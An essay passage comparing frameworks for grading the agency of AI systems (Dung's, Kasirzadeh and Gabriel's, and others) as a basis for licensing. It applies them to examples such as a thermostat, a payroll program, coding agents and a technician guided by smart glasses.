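A regulator deciding which systems need a licence has to give a yes-or-no answer, and a five-part profile doesn't provide one. Companies also need to know in advance whether their systems need a licence. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (Naidoo, 2023) proposes a framework for grading or ranking AI systems and judging whether a system is suitable for a particular field, as an alternative to sorting systems into tiers of risk.

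A single score makes sense here if the regulator chooses the weights for a stated purpose. For example, it could collect accident records and find the weights that best predict serious harm. Efficacy might then count for far more than intentionality. The regulator could test the score by checking whether systems above the line cause more harm. But the score would measure risk, so a high value would not mean that a system was more of an agent.

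Without such evidence, a sum can give very different systems the same score. ChatGPT-3.5's levels add up to 10, and so do those of Knight Capital's trading router if we rate it A.4, E.4, GC.1 and G.1, which seems plausible. A regulator with a cut-off of 11 would not require a licence for the router, which lost more than $460 million.

The regulator could instead require a licence for any system with at least A.3 and E.3. That rule covers the router, Waymo's car and Claude with tools, but not AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5. It gives a yes-or-no answer and uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order doesn't change the result. Someone still has to set each threshold, and companies may try to stay just below it. For example, a company could turn on approval requests to lower its agent's autonomy rating, knowing that its customers will approve everything.

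Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give another reason to keep the dimensions separate after the licensing decision. They would use autonomy to decide how closely to monitor an agent and efficacy to decide what safety measures it needs. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that an agent is doing what people want, and generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough. Two systems with the same total could need quite different safeguards.

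### The six examples under two frameworks

The next table applies Dung's framework and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's to the six examples. The ratings for language models come from the original papers, and the other entries are judgements based on the wording of the levels.

| Example | Goal-directedness (Dung) | Autonomy (Dung) | Efficacy (Dung) | Planning (Dung) | Intentionality (Dung) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
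|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal, if any | Minimal | High | None | None | A.1 or A.4, E.3, GC.1, G.1 |
| Payroll program | Probably none | None | None | None | None | A.1 or A.4, E.2 or E.3, GC.1 or GC.2, G.1 |
| Image classifier | None | None | None | None | None | A.1, E.2, GC.0 or GC.1, G.1 |
| Chat-only language model | Minimal | None | None | Minimal | Disputed | A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 |
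| Coding agent | Probably high | None, if it waits for a task | Low, while supervised | More than minimal | Disputed | A.3 or A.4, E.3, GC.4, G.3 |
| Human technician | High | High | High | High | High | A.3 or A.4, E.4, GC.5, G.3 or higher |

Dung's framework ranks the chat model outright above the payroll program. The program probably has no goals, and he holds that a system without goals scores zero on every other dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework doesn't necessarily give the same ranking, because the payroll program can move money by itself and the chat model can't.

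The zero rule also makes the thermostat's profile unstable. The thermostat has high efficacy and some autonomy if we decide that it has a goal, and neither if we decide that it doesn't. It would be odd for such a large difference to depend on a judgement that even Dennett's followers find borderline.

In Dung's framework, the coding agent doesn't rank above the thermostat, though most people would expect it to. The thermostat starts itself and heats the room without help. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, the agent dominates the thermostat if we give the thermostat A.1 for doing a single task. If we give the thermostat A.4 because it needs no supervision, the agent dominates only if the agent also has A.4. The technician dominates all the others in Dung's framework, but in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's she is certain to dominate the thermostat only if she has A.4.

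The chat model's planning score depends on how its developers built it. Dung points out that a chatbot with no memory between conversations is severely limited in long-term planning. A version that keeps notes about each user might score higher with the same underlying model.

### Fixed workflows and learned components

Many products sold as AI agents are fixed workflows with a language model inside. Suppose a program finds a missing timesheet and uses a model to write to the employee's manager. When the manager replies, the model extracts the number of hours, and the program pays the wages. The model can discuss almost any subject, but the workflow only handles missing timesheets. The workflow should therefore be graded G.1, even if the model should be graded G.3.

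Companies disagree about whether this workflow is an agent. Bent quotes Anthropic's definition, which requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. The workflow doesn't meet this definition because programmers fixed the order of the steps. She also quotes a definition from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. It requires only that a model decide "the control flow of an application". The workflow would meet that definition if the model decided whether a reply was clear enough to act on or needed a second email.

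Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents which only carry out predefined workflows may need little oversight. That seems right about the order of the steps, but less so about what happens within them. A fixed workflow can prevent the model from taking an unexpected action and still pass on the model's mistakes. If the manager writes "38, not 83 as I said earlier" and the model picks out 83, the program will pay for 83 hours.

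Conventional software with a learned component causes a different problem. A thermostat might record when a family gets up and heat the house beforehand. In Wissuchek and Zschech's framework, its environmental score then rises from 5 to 6 because it uses memory to guide its decisions. It becomes a "task agent", the same type as Microsoft's Copilot Agents.

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Whether a learning thermostat passes depends on what it learns. One that learns only when people get up would fail, because it doesn't learn what its own actions do. If an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler, it would start cooling the house before people got up. A thermostat that learned how the temperature changed after each action would pass, because it could detect the difference and stop.

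Many learned components don't learn while they are in use. For example, a payroll program might include a model trained on old payslips to flag unusual payments. The model's rules are harder to read than tax tables but just as fixed, so unless someone retrains it, it will respond to the same payslip next year as it does this year.

### People who follow a machine's instructions

Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that monitor what a wearer is doing and guide her through a task. The glasses act on the physical world only through her, but they detect the result and adjust the next instruction. If a technician wore them to take a scan, the instructions would cover where to hold the probe and when to move it.

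The glasses do most of the planning, but the technician carries out every action, so Dung's framework gives the glasses no efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework gives them some efficacy in a mediated environment, and perhaps a good deal if she follows every instruction.

Her own profile depends on whether we grade her abilities or what she does during the scan. She can plan, set goals and reflect on her reasons, but she may do very little of this during the scan. Soltanzadeh would say that someone who only follows a system's recommendations can have less agency than the system.

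She should still be rated differently from a robotic arm, because she can lift the probe when the patient winces, even if the glasses have told her to press harder. A rating based only on scans that went smoothly would miss this. To find out how much agency she has during the task, a researcher would need to include some instructions that she has good reason to refuse and see whether she notices.
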